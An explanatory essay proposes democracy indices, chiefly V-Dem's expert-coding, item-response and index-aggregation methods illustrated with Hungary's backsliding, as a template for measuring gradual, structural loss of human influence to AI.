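# Democracy Indices as a Model for Measuring Gradual Human Disempowerment by AI

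## Two kinds of loss that happen in small steps

Democracy indices regularly rate how democratic the world's countries are. Researchers, journalists and governments use them to follow political change over years and decades, including slow, lawful change. Gradual disempowerment is a newer idea from research on artificial intelligence (AI). It means the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Loss of democracy and loss of influence to AI are both hard to measure because they can happen in small steps, many of them legal and some of them popular, and nobody can point to the day the loss happened. Democracy researchers have worked on this problem for decades, so their methods are an obvious place to look for anyone who wants to measure gradual disempowerment.

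V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, where its institute opened in 2014. Each year it publishes a report and a free dataset of scores for most countries on hundreds of questions, with some scores going back to 1789. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has rated countries since the early 1970s. In its yearly survey, *Freedom in the World*, it scores each country on political rights and civil liberties and labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

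### Coups and slower methods

Autocratization, the broadest term in the field, covers any substantial move away from democracy, whether it starts in a democracy or in an autocracy. Democratic backsliding is autocratization that starts in a democracy. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) defined it as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. She also argued that the term covers too many processes and kinds of actors to mean much unless it is broken down, and she divided it into six varieties.

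| Variety | What happens | Trend Bermeo reported |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the executive and set no end to their own rule | Falling since the Cold War |
| Executive coup | A freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright | Five in the 1990s, one between 2000 and 2013 |
| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify counts | Falling |
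| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise new elections and a better democracy | From 35% of successful coups before 1990 to 85% after |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected executive weakens the checks on its own power one by one, usually by legal means | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day, rarely with an obvious breach of law | Rising |

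Later authors often use "backsliding" only for the slow varieties. Somer and McCoy (2026), for instance, use it in *Alarm or Caution?* to mean the piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments.

Coups are events that can be dated. Officers toppled Mali's democracy in March 2012, and Thailand's military seized power in May 2014. So Bermeo could chart attempted and successful coups as a percentage of the world's democracies from 1950 to 2014. She had only country histories, and no such chart, for executive aggrandizement, which she judged the more common form of backsliding.

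Bermeo's account of executive aggrandizement explains the missing chart, because the process involves no illegal act to count. Nobody leaves office. Instead, an elected leader makes a series of institutional changes, each of which leaves opponents a little less able to contest what the leader wants. The changes pass through a legislature, a referendum, a new constitutional assembly or a friendly court. Bermeo defines this variety by how the changes are authorized. Voters or their representatives approve each one, or a freely elected official decrees it, so the leader can present it as the product of a democratic mandate.

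### Hungary from 2010

Bermeo mentioned Hungary's Viktor Orbán only in passing, as an obvious parallel to her main cases, but his sixteen years as prime minister show the pattern well. His party, Fidesz, came to power in the spring of 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without a single opposition vote. A short selection of what followed:

- **November 2010.** Parliament narrowed the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws.
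- **April 2011.** Parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which reserved many subjects for laws that only a two-thirds majority can change.
- **December 2011.** A new election law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and credited the surplus votes of winning candidates to their party's national list.
- **January 2012.** András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, lost his post years before the end of his term. He had criticized the government's judicial reforms; the legal form of his removal was a reorganization of the court.
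- **December 2023.** Parliament created a Sovereignty Protection Office to look into foreign influence. Orbán's opponents saw it as a tool for intimidating critics and independent media.

The case that Hungarian democracy seriously declined rests on several changes taken together: a weaker constitutional court, then a constitution written by one party, then election rules that favored the largest party, then the departure of the most senior critic in the judiciary. It is hard to call any one of these changes the end of Hungarian democracy. The Netherlands has no constitutional court, and British election rules also turn a modest lead in votes into a large majority of seats. Hungary also kept holding elections, which Fidesz won in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

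On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost Hungary's election to Tisza, an opposition party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar. With almost 99% of the votes counted, Tisza had 53% of the vote, against 38% for Fidesz and its ally. Gizińska (2026) noted in *Elections in Hungary* that the electoral system favors the winner, so Tisza's 53% of the vote gave it 138 of the 199 seats, or 69%. Tisza thus won its own two-thirds majority under rules that Orbán's majority had written. Four days before the vote, Somer and McCoy had listed Hungary among nine countries where democracy was still eroding. Their data on recoveries gave them little reason to expect the reversal. Of twenty-five countries with backsliding since 1990, they found that four had returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had held it for more than five years.

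The new government used constitutional amendments to undo Orbán's system, as he had used them to build it. A June amendment limited prime ministers to eight years in office, and Bayer (2026) reported in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* that the limit also counts Orbán's past years. In July parliament voted 139 to 6, with Fidesz absent, for an amendment that ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee. He left office within the week, according to the Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). The same amendment reversed several of the earlier steps. It extended the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction to budget and tax matters and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, according to *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* by the Moldovan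 broadcaster ProTV. The government also suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office.

Observers disagree about whether these changes repair the earlier damage or repeat it. AP, in *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), quoted Magyar, who spoke of "the transition to democracy", and the leader of the Fidesz group, who said the amendment "undermines the rule of law and restricts democracy". Fidesz has an interest in that verdict, but others were also uneasy. Human Rights Watch thought the constitutional tinkering recalled the Fidesz era, and Amnesty International held that Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure. ProTV reported that Baka, the judge whom the old majority had pushed out, considered Magyar's course justified, provided it leads to a new constitutional order.

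That order is still some way off. On 4 December 2026 Magyar opened a public consultation on a draft law about how to write the next constitution. Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government would write the text, a forty-member body of party, civic and legal nominees would comment on it, and voters would confirm it in a referendum. The draft sets no deadline for the constitution.

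In Hungary, a two-thirds vote to shorten an official's term has the same legal form in 2026 as it did in 2011. Counting legal changes cannot distinguish the two votes, so anyone scoring them has to judge what each one did to the checks on power.

### Losing influence to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the other kind of loss. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. The paper calls this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally use for whether an AI system does what people intend. Part of this alignment is explicit, because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The paper suggests that an implicit source may well be more important: economies, states and cultures run on human labor and thought, so they cannot stray too far from human needs without breaking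 down.

The state is their clearest example. Governments need taxpayers, so they have reason to keep people productive and educated. They also need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse an order, and officials, who use discretion in applying the law. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security service. If AI systems produced most of the taxable output, did most of the policing, and drafted and applied most of the rules, elections might continue, but a government that ignored the result would face much milder consequences.

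The economic loss is similar. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output and pay for labor about 60%. People can steer production because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because their work is worth paying for. If AI replaces that work, they will lose their spending power too without redistribution on an unprecedented scale. In culture, the damage harmful ideas could do has always been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers ran out of followers. AI systems that create and spread ideas would remove that limit.

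This can happen without any AI plotting it. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that societal systems such as the economy and the state cannot be relied on to correct one another. For example, a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income solves the economic problem, but it makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the people at the end of this process as "disempowered", meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and argue that the condition could be permanent.

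Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Their main present-day evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This supports the premise, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the historical literature and found support for a link between need and rights: European states passed many of their suffrage laws around major wars, when they wanted soldiers and taxes, and industrial economies came to depend on educated workers. But he also found little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy, which counts against the idea that fear of revolt drove elites to share power. He separates the reasons democracies arose from the reasons they last,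 such as faster growth and better decisions. If democracies now last mainly because of these advantages, losing the original need would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, unless AI erodes the advantages too, which von Knebel thinks it could.

Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This creates a deeper problem for testing the premise, since nobody can compare societies with and without implicit alignment. The argument is a plausible forecast from incentives, and the case for measuring early does not depend on being sure it is right.

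The authors distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, and each would require measuring different things. In the relative case, people keep their wealth, or even gain, while their share of influence shrinks. This could pass unnoticed. In a hypothetical economy where households account for 70% of demand, if their spending doubled while the whole economy grew tenfold, with the difference going to AI systems that buy from one another, households would be twice as rich but their share of demand would drop to 14%. In politics, the relative case might look like good government, with less crime and quicker services, while elections decide less and less. In the absolute case, which everybody would recognize, people struggle to get land, energy or food in an economy that is rich on paper, or live under laws they cannot understand without a machine's help.

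By then people would have little power to respond, because their votes, purchasing power and public debate would already have lost much of their influence. The paper therefore argues for detecting and measuring the loss while it is still relative, and it sketches some economic, cultural and political metrics. It acknowledges that there is often no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members, and it leaves open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

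### The problem the two share

The claim that democratic backsliding and gradual disempowerment pose the same measurement problem is an inference from comparing these accounts. Bermeo was not writing about AI, Kulveit and colleagues do not offer democracy indices as a template, and von Knebel connects backsliding with automation as cause and effect. The inference holds better in some respects than in others. For example, a society can become disempowered without anyone setting out to take power.

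The comparison holds well for the size of the steps. Redrawing a district boundary and letting software choose a company's suppliers are both unremarkable decisions. Each has a respectable reason behind it, and Bermeo points out that established democracies change their election and media laws all the time. Scoring each step separately would show little change, so a measure has to track the overall level of democracy or human control that results from them.

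The two kinds of loss are also alike in lacking a final event. Bermeo observed that slow slides away from democracy often lack the "bright spark" that brings people into the streets, so the absence affects resistance as well as record-keeping. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, a study of sixteen cases, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) count incremental abuse among the causes of backsliding because it divides and disorients the opposition. Gradual disempowerment would have no natural date either, so anyone who wants to date it would have to adopt a rule for doing so.

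The hardest part is that people disagree in good faith about whether they are losing anything. Somer and McCoy call this "regime uncertainty" and illustrate it with Türkiye's 2010 referendum, in which the government put twenty-six constitutional amendments to voters as one package. Most were welcome reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but a few made it possible to pack the courts. Many democrats voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes". Others saw a possibly irreversible threat, and a third group saw the threat but voted yes anyway, hoping to keep the government on a moderate path. According to Bermeo, the president then gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges, and after a further law in 2014, more than three thousand judges lost their posts within six months.

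A society that hands decisions to AI would have the same dispute, with less history to help settle it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A hospital that lets software schedule its operating rooms, for example, has not obviously given up anything. The paper also expresses the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as a subtraction, but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

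## How V-Dem turns expert judgments into scores

Democracy has no agreed unit of measurement either. V-Dem's researchers ask people who know a country well, called expert coders, a fixed set of multiple-choice questions and combine their answers with a statistical model. Each scored question is called an indicator, and version 16 of the dataset (v16), from March 2026, has 531 of them. Research assistants can look some of them up, such as the number of chambers in a legislature. Others, such as the question about media censorship, require judgment.

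### A question with five answers

V-Dem asks its coders: "Does the government directly or indirectly attempt to censor the print or broadcast media?" They choose among five answers, for which Our World in Data's *Government censorship of the media (central estimate)* (2026) gives the v16 wording. In short form:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Censorship is direct and routine |
| 1 | Censorship is indirect but still routine |
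| 2 | Censorship is direct, but only on especially sensitive issues |
| 3 | Censorship is indirect, and only on especially sensitive issues |
| 4 | The government rarely tries to censor major media, and officials caught doing so usually face punishment |

Under the coding instructions, indirect censorship includes politically motivated awards of broadcast frequencies, advertising that goes only to selected outlets, and onerous registration rules. A government can do most of this lawfully. As with Hungary's constitutional changes, legal form is a poor guide, so coders report what the government does to the media in practice. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026) explains that V-Dem sometimes has separate indicators for formal rules and actual practice, and that its indices then rely mainly on the indicators of practice.

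Coders can judge the same facts differently because the scale does not define "routine" or "especially sensitive issues". If a government withholds advertising from three critical newspapers in one year, one coder might call that routine, while another might see three incidents over a single sensitive subject. The answers are also only ranked, so the step from 0 to 1 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

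### The coders

V-Dem groups its questions into surveys by theme, such as the media, the judiciary or elections, and aims for five coders per survey in each country. For v16 it recruited an average of 5.1. It usually signs up seven or more, because some never start or finish. Few specialists can cover more than a handful of themes, so over the years V-Dem has worked with an average of 38 coders per country and more than 5,000 in all. Coders receive little pay. Three quarters have doctorates, and roughly 70% work at universities.

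At least three of the five experts should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, which guards against a Western or Northern slant. V-Dem makes exceptions for a few countries where qualified people independent of the regime are hard to find, or where taking part could put them at risk. It rejects candidates who are or have been closely associated with a political party, senior government officials or a politically affiliated think tank. If V-Dem cannot find enough impartial people, it looks for a panel with a range of political views.

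V-Dem keeps the coders' names secret and will neither confirm nor deny that a given person took part. Some governments would punish coders, and nobody can predict which other governments will turn repressive later. International bodies also use the scores in assessments that can affect a country's standing, so governments have a reason to try to influence the coders. The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the panel for a particular country is balanced, but they can still check the ratings because V-Dem publishes each coder's answers without names, along with estimates of each coder's reliability.

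Coders work alone through a website and do not discuss their ratings with one another. About 81% use the English questionnaire, and the rest use French, Spanish or Russian translations. Coders also state how confident they are in each rating, on a scale from 1 to 100.

At the end, each coder fills in a questionnaire about personal background and views on democracy. V-Dem has tested whether any of this predicts how coders rate. Coppedge and colleagues report that only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts judging more harshly than foreign ones. Domestic coders may hold their own country to a higher standard, or they may know about abuses that foreigners miss, so the finding doesn't show who is right. The exceptions to the three-in-five rule could still matter. A country too dangerous for domestic coders is probably repressive, and a panel of mostly foreign coders would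 tend to give it milder raw ratings than a normal panel.

### Why an average misleads

Many expert surveys combine their coders' answers by averaging them. In *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (2018), Marquardt and Pemstein warned that the average may be inaccurate, because experts vary in how much they know and in how they interpret the scale. Differences in interpretation are easy to overlook, since five coders who all answer 3 appear to agree even if they have quite different amounts of censorship in mind.

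An average also depends on who is on the panel. If five coders rate a country 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 2.6. If one of the coders who gave a 3 retires and a stricter successor rates the same facts a 2, the average drops to 2.4, although the government has done nothing new. This is a serious fault in an index meant to detect slow decline, because a real decline over a year might be no larger. Turnover is also common. After the first round of coding, which covered 1900 to 2012, V-Dem had to recruit some 1,700 more coders to replace people who left and to staff new surveys.

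### The model in symbols

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains that V-Dem instead uses item response theory. The method comes from educational testing, where it is used to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. V-Dem uses the coders' ratings to estimate a country's freedom from censorship.

Call this freedom *z*, for one country in one year. It is a latent trait, meaning a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to estimate from ratings. Coder *r* perceives it with some error:

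pᵣ = z + eᵣ

The errors are random and average out to zero, but their typical size, σᵣ, differs from coder to coder. The coder then has to turn a perception into one of the five answers. Each coder has a personal set of rating thresholds, the points on the latent trait at which that coder moves from one answer to the next. Five answers need four thresholds, from τᵣ₁ (between 0 and 1) up to τᵣ₄ (between 3 and 4). Coder *r* answers 2 when the perception falls between the second and the third:

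τᵣ₂ < pᵣ ≤ τᵣ₃

A strict coder has high thresholds, so a country needs more freedom to earn a given answer. Combining the two steps gives the probability of a 2:

Pr(answer = 2) = Φ((τᵣ₃ − z) / σᵣ) − Φ((τᵣ₂ − z) / σᵣ)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula gives the chance that the coder's perception, including their error, falls between the two thresholds. The other four answers have similar formulas.

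The inverse of the error size, βᵣ = 1/σᵣ, measures the coder's reliability. A coder with a high βᵣ closely follows real differences between years and countries, while the answers of a coder with a βᵣ near zero are mostly noise. The estimate of *z* is in effect an average of the coders' perceptions that gives more weight to reliable coders. The software estimates βᵣ from how coders agree and disagree across all the ratings, so V-Dem does not have to know in advance who is reliable.

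With about five answers per case, the data alone are not enough to estimate so many unknowns. Pemstein and colleagues therefore give the model priors, which are starting assumptions that the ratings can revise. One prior keeps βᵣ from being negative, which assumes that every coder at least knows which end of the scale is better.

To keep thresholds from differing too much, the model also treats a coder's thresholds as scattered around the average for coders of the same country, and the country averages as scattered around a world average, with a variance of 0.2 at each level. (Strictly, this applies to each threshold divided by the coder's σᵣ.) A variance of 0.2 puts about two thirds of coders within 0.45 of their country's average, on a scale where the starting values for all countries and years have a standard deviation of 1. Pemstein and colleagues admit that 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary.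 They chose it after much experimentation, as a compromise between letting coders differ without limit and assuming that they do not differ at all, which is the usual practice in expert surveys.

V-Dem bases the prior for *z* on the average of the coders' raw answers, weighted by each coder's stated confidence. If one coder answers 2 with a confidence of 90 and another answers 3 with a confidence of 60, the weighted average is 2.4 instead of 2.5. V-Dem then rescales these averages so that their mean over all countries and years is zero. The prior is loose, with a variance of 1, so the ratings can move the estimate well away from it.

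Pemstein and colleagues made this choice after first trying the standard prior, which starts every country at zero. For an indicator of political killings, that prior pulled the Netherlands toward the middle of the world distribution. The Dutch estimate even dropped in 2013 and 2014, the only years in which every coder agreed that the country was free of political killings. With the new prior, those two years got the highest scores in the Dutch series. The drawback is that the estimate stays close to the raw average, and keeps its faults, when the model has little information about how strict a country's coders are.

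### A strict and a lenient coder

A small invented example shows how the parts fit together. Anna and Ben rate censorship in the same country and year. Anna is strict and answers 2. Ben is lenient and answers 3. Both are fairly reliable, with a typical error of 0.5, and the model has already estimated their thresholds from other cases:

| Answer | Anna gives it when she perceives | Ben gives it when he perceives |
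|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 or less | −1.5 or less |
| 1 | −0.9 to −0.1 | −1.5 to −0.7 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.7 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 4 | More than 1.5 | More than 0.9 |

Anna's 2 means she perceives a level between −0.1 and 0.7, and Ben's 3 means he perceives one between 0.1 and 0.9. These ranges overlap from 0.1 to 0.7, so Anna and Ben may well agree about the country and differ only in how they use the scale.

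The formula measures how strongly Anna's and Ben's answers favor one level over another. If the true level is 0.4, Anna has a 57% chance of answering 2 and Ben has a 57% chance of answering 3, so the chance of getting both answers is about 32%. If the true level is 1.2, that chance drops to 4%. Suppose the average rating worldwide is 2, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Their average answer of 2.5 then becomes a starting value of (2.5 − 2) / 1.25 = 0.4, and the final estimate is also 0.4. According to the model, there is a 68% chance that the true level is between about 0.04 and 0.76.

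Here the raw average and the model agree because one strict and one lenient coder cancel out. They would disagree if one panel were all strict and another all lenient. Suppose two coders as strict as Anna rate one country and both answer 2, while two coders as lenient as Ben rate a second country and both answer 3. The raw averages differ by a full point, or 0.8 on the rescaled version. The model's estimates are about 0.26 and 0.54, a gap of less than 0.3, and the ranges around them overlap heavily. Some gap remains, partly because the prior still depends on the raw averages and partly because the answers slightly favor the second country.

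### Comparing coders who know different countries

The thresholds were given in the example, but in practice V-Dem has to estimate them. This is fairly easy within one country, because coders typically rate the same long run of years. If Anna's answers are regularly a point below Ben's, she is stricter than he is.

The problem is harder across countries because most coders rate only one country. If every coder for Denmark gives its press freedom a 4, V-Dem cannot tell from those answers alone whether the press is free or the coders are lenient. It uses several kinds of overlap in what coders rate to distinguish the two.

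In bridge coding, one coder rates several countries so that the model can compare different coders' standards. A bridge coder answers the same surveys for a second country over the same years, from 1900 or from 2005 to the present. If someone rates both Denmark and Poland, the model can compare that person with the other coders in each country, and so compare the two panels. Because the model groups thresholds by country, these ratings also inform its threshold estimates for coders in those countries who have rated only one country. Coppedge and colleagues give the number of bridge coders as about 600 (about 12% of all coders) in one passage and about 700 in another. Bridge coders rate 2.5 countries on average. V-Dem now asks them to pick countries that have few bridge coders, since weakly connected panels benefit most from another link.

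Bridge coding works only if each coder applies the same standard to both countries. Pemstein and colleagues concede that a coder may use different thresholds for different countries, and are considering ways to allow for this.

In lateral coding, coders rate several other countries for only one date, usually 1 January 2012. About 350 coders have done this, rating an average of 5.5 countries each. Their ratings help V-Dem estimate coders' thresholds and reliability, and since version 10 V-Dem has used them only for that purpose. Previously, V-Dem also counted them toward the rated countries' scores, so a country's score could jump in the one year that outside coders rated it.

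Many coders do not feel able to judge a second country, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short invented cases that many coders rate. A vignette for the censorship question might describe a government that lets newspapers print what they like but has twice cancelled the license of a television station that criticized the army. The vignettes name no country or year, and their writers try to place each one near the boundary between two answers, where strict and lenient coders are most likely to disagree. Because the coders all read the same facts, differences in their answers mostly come from differences in how they use the scale.

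The first batch, in 2015 and 2016, had 116 vignettes for 31 questions and was shown to 599 coders from 94 countries. Vignettes now cover nearly all the questions that coders answer. They are optional, but often close to 80% of returning coders complete some. After every update, V-Dem checks whether coders rank the vignettes in a consistent order and rewrites the vignettes that fail. In 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the worst-performing vignettes.

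The last device, merging unchanged years, requires nothing from coders. If no coder changes an answer for a country between 1960 and 1985, the model treats the whole period as one observation. Coders tend to judge periods instead of single years, and the website lets them drag one answer across several decades. Treating each year as a separate observation would therefore count one judgment twenty-six times and make the coders look more reliable than they are. Merging also gives bridge coders more weight, because long stable stretches from coders who know only one country no longer dominate the data. But V-Dem has to assume that a coder who stopped partway through a stable period would have kept giving the same answer.

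Under the merging rule, a slow decline doesn't change an indicator until it pushes at least one coder over a threshold. If a country's freedom from censorship slides gradually from 0.8 to 0, Anna lowers her answer from 3 to 2 when it falls below 0.7, and Ben does the same only when it falls below 0.1. Such differences in strictness are useful because a panel of five coders with slightly different thresholds can register a slide in several small steps, while five identical coders would all change their answers at once.

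These links are still too few. Coppedge and colleagues write that even extensive bridge coding does not fully solve the problem of comparing countries, and for a typical indicator, one to three countries have no link to the rest. Tracking one country over time depends less on these links, because mostly the same experts rate its earlier and later years.

### How certain a score is

For each country and year, the software draws 1,800 plausible values of *z*. V-Dem publishes the median as its estimate, along with a 68% credible interval, the range that has a 68% probability of containing the true value, given the model and the data. Even if the model is right, the true value has about one chance in three of lying outside that range. Intervals widen when few coders rate a case and when coders disagree in ways that their thresholds and reliability do not explain.

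Estimates usually fall between −5 and 5, with 0 near the average of all countries and years. Because few readers can interpret a censorship score of 0.4, V-Dem also translates the estimates back to the original scale. On that scale, a country with a 90% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being a 3 scores 3.9.

V-Dem tells users that if the intervals of two estimates do not overlap, they can be confident that the difference is not due to measurement error. A gradual decline can take years to meet this standard. If a country loses 0.1 a year on an indicator whose intervals extend 0.3 in each direction, the first and latest intervals stop overlapping only in the seventh year of decline. Pemstein and colleagues consider the overlap rule a reasonable rule of thumb, but recommend calculating the probability of a change directly from the draws.

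V-Dem could narrow its intervals by assuming that each year resembles the one before. Pemstein and colleagues tried this, again with political killings, and the results for Germany were plainly wrong. Every coder had put the years of the Holocaust in the lowest category, but Germany's high postwar scores pulled the estimates for those years substantially upward. The researchers dropped the assumption and accepted wider intervals. The model therefore does not assume that gradual change is more likely than sudden change.

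Each release also re-estimates past years, so a country's 2015 score can differ between v15 and v16. V-Dem therefore warns on its *Download the data* page against comparing absolute index values between versions. Anyone checking whether a country has declined should use the whole series from one release.

### When all the coders shift together

Tracking one country over time also has a weakness, because in the model each coder's thresholds stay fixed. Anna is treated as having the same standards in 2025 as in 2012. V-Dem has already found two groups of coders whose standards depended on the period they were considering.

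One group is historians who rate the years before 1900 and about twenty years after. Many of them rate those later years higher than coders of the modern period do, probably because they are used to countries that were far less democratic. The other group joined after the first round and initially rated only the years from 2005 on, so they may have been comparing each year with recent decades instead of the whole twentieth century. V-Dem measures the average gap between each group and the coders who rated the full period, using years that both rated, and corrects the starting value for *z* by that amount. Since version 10, it has also asked new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, which brings their ratings closer to those of the long-serving coders.

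Both corrections require a comparison group that rated the same years by a different standard. If every coder becomes stricter at the same time, no such group exists.

Suppose news of democratic decline around the world makes both Anna and Ben stricter, and each raises every threshold by 0.6, the same as the existing gap between their thresholds. Censorship in their country has not changed, and *z* is still 0.4. Anna's answer drops from 2 to 1 and Ben's from 3 to 2. The model still uses their old thresholds, under which Anna's 1 means a level between −0.9 and −0.1 and Ben's 2 means a level between −0.7 and 0.1. The estimate falls from 0.4 to −0.4, with an interval from about −0.76 to −0.04. This does not overlap with the old interval, which ran from 0.04 to 0.76, so by V-Dem's rule a user could be confident that the country had declined.

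If only one coder out of five had shifted, the other four would have held the estimate roughly in place. When all five shift together, they disagree with each other exactly as much as before, and the model uses disagreement to detect differences in strictness. Pemstein and colleagues state that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases that varying thresholds do not cover. These include time-varying coder bias, a shift over time in how strictly coders judge, when all coders share it. Researchers dispute whether such a shared shift has occurred, but the model alone could not rule it out.

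V-Dem's annual checks are also unlikely to detect a gradual change in standards that all coders share. V-Dem compares each coder's new ratings with that person's earlier pattern and with other coders' ratings of the same cases, and it looks for scores that jump across the board in the latest years. It presumes strongly that ratings are plausible and follows up only the most extreme cases, typically fewer than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 coders active in an update. In more than ten years, it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people. These checks can catch a careless individual, but a coder who grows slightly stricter every year at the same pace as everyone else still matches the other coders and never produces an extreme jump.

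## How indicators are combined into one number

V-Dem's measurement model produces a separate estimate for each indicator. To measure whether a country as a whole has become less democratic, V-Dem has to combine these estimates, which means deciding how much clean elections can make up for a censored press. That decision affects how early and how strongly a gradual decline shows up in the final score.

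V-Dem publishes five overall indices of democracy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers elections, suffrage, elected officials, association and expression. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties. V-Dem's yearly report mostly uses the LDI because backsliding under elected leaders usually weakens those checks.

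### From indicators to components

V-Dem first groups indicators that share an underlying concept. Freedom of expression, for example, includes the censorship indicator and indicators of media bias, self-censorship, harassment of journalists and people's freedom to discuss politics. V-Dem combines most groups by Bayesian factor analysis, which assumes that a single hidden quantity underlies the whole group and gives the most weight to the indicators that track it most closely. This works well when the indicators rise and fall together, as Coppedge and colleagues report that they generally do. But if a government adopts a new tactic that lowers only one indicator in the group, the combined score falls by only a fraction of that indicator's change.

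V-Dem repeats the factor analysis 600 times for each group, each time with a different set of plausible values for the indicators. It then draws 900 values for each component and applies the index formula to every draw. The median result becomes the published score, and the spread gives the 68% credible interval. Combining only the best estimates would leave out the coders' disagreements and make the final index look more certain than it is.

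The components also need a common scale. V-Dem converts the hidden quantity to a number between 0 and 1 with Φ, the same bell-curve function used in the measurement model. This compresses differences at both ends of the scale, so the first losses in a very strong democracy barely change the component. For example, a fall in the hidden quantity from 2.5 to 2 lowers the converted score from 0.99 to 0.98, while an equal fall from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 0.84 to 0.69.

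### Half average, half product

The EDI has five components, which follow the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of the institutions of electoral democracy:

| Symbol | Component | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| O | Elected officials | 1/8 |
| C | Clean elections | 1/4 |
| A | Freedom of association | 1/4 |
| S | Suffrage | 1/8 |
| X | Freedom of expression and alternative sources of information | 1/4 |

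The formula takes half of their product and half of their weighted average:

EDI = ½ (O × C × A × S × X) + ½ (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The two halves come from two theories of how attributes define a concept. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori held that every defining attribute is necessary. If the government bars opposition candidates, it hardly matters that all adults can vote. Multiplication fits this view because it is a weakest-link rule, in which a zero on any component makes the whole product zero and a low score on one reduces the value of the others.

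The other theory treats the attributes as a family resemblance, in which strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another, so their scores are added. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections, with Italy under Mussolini. Swiss women could still join associations, protest and read an independent press, so their situation was less undemocratic than that of Italians who could do none of these things. The researchers found both theories valid and had no strong reason to prefer one, so they gave them equal weight in the formula.

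Elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of the other components in the average, because a country can score well on them by meeting formal criteria. But suffrage still has a large effect through the product. A country with full suffrage and 0.9 on everything else has an EDI of about 0.78. If it took the vote away from half its adults, the average would drop by only 0.06, but the product would be cut in half and the EDI would fall to 0.59.

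A narrower decline shows the difference between the two halves more clearly. Suppose a country starts at 0.9 on all five components, and then freedom of expression alone falls to 0.6:

| | Weighted average | Product | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| Expression falls to 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.394 | 0.609 |
| Loss | 0.075 | 0.197 | 0.136 |

Before free expression declines, a country at 90% of the maximum on all five components scores only about 0.75 overall, because multiplying the components compounds their small shortfalls. The decline then lowers the overall score nearly twice as much as it would in a plain weighted average.

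The same loss lowers the EDI much less in a weaker democracy. If the other four components stood at 0.4, a fall in expression from 0.9 to 0.6 would lower it by only 0.04, because the product would already be close to zero. Similarly, when all five components fall together, a drop from 1 to 0.9 lowers the EDI by about 0.25, but a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.06. The formula is therefore most sensitive to the early part of a decline, which is useful for an early warning and partly offsets the squeezing at the top of the component scales. It also magnifies mistakes in strong democracies. If coders wrongly mark down expression in one, the EDI moves three times as much as it would for the same mistake in a weak democracy.

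Coppedge and colleagues tested several alternatives, including pure addition, pure multiplication and versions with different weights. Their results correlate with the official index at 0.94 to 0.99, because most of the components are themselves strongly correlated. This is good evidence that the choice of formula hardly changes which countries count as more democratic than others, but weaker evidence that it hardly changes the size of a measured decline. Most of the variation in such a dataset is between places as different as Denmark and North Korea, which any sensible formula will rank correctly. In the table above, the same event lowers one country's score by 0.075, 0.136 or 0.197 depending on the formula, and formulas that differ this much on a single decline can still correlate almost perfectly across the world.

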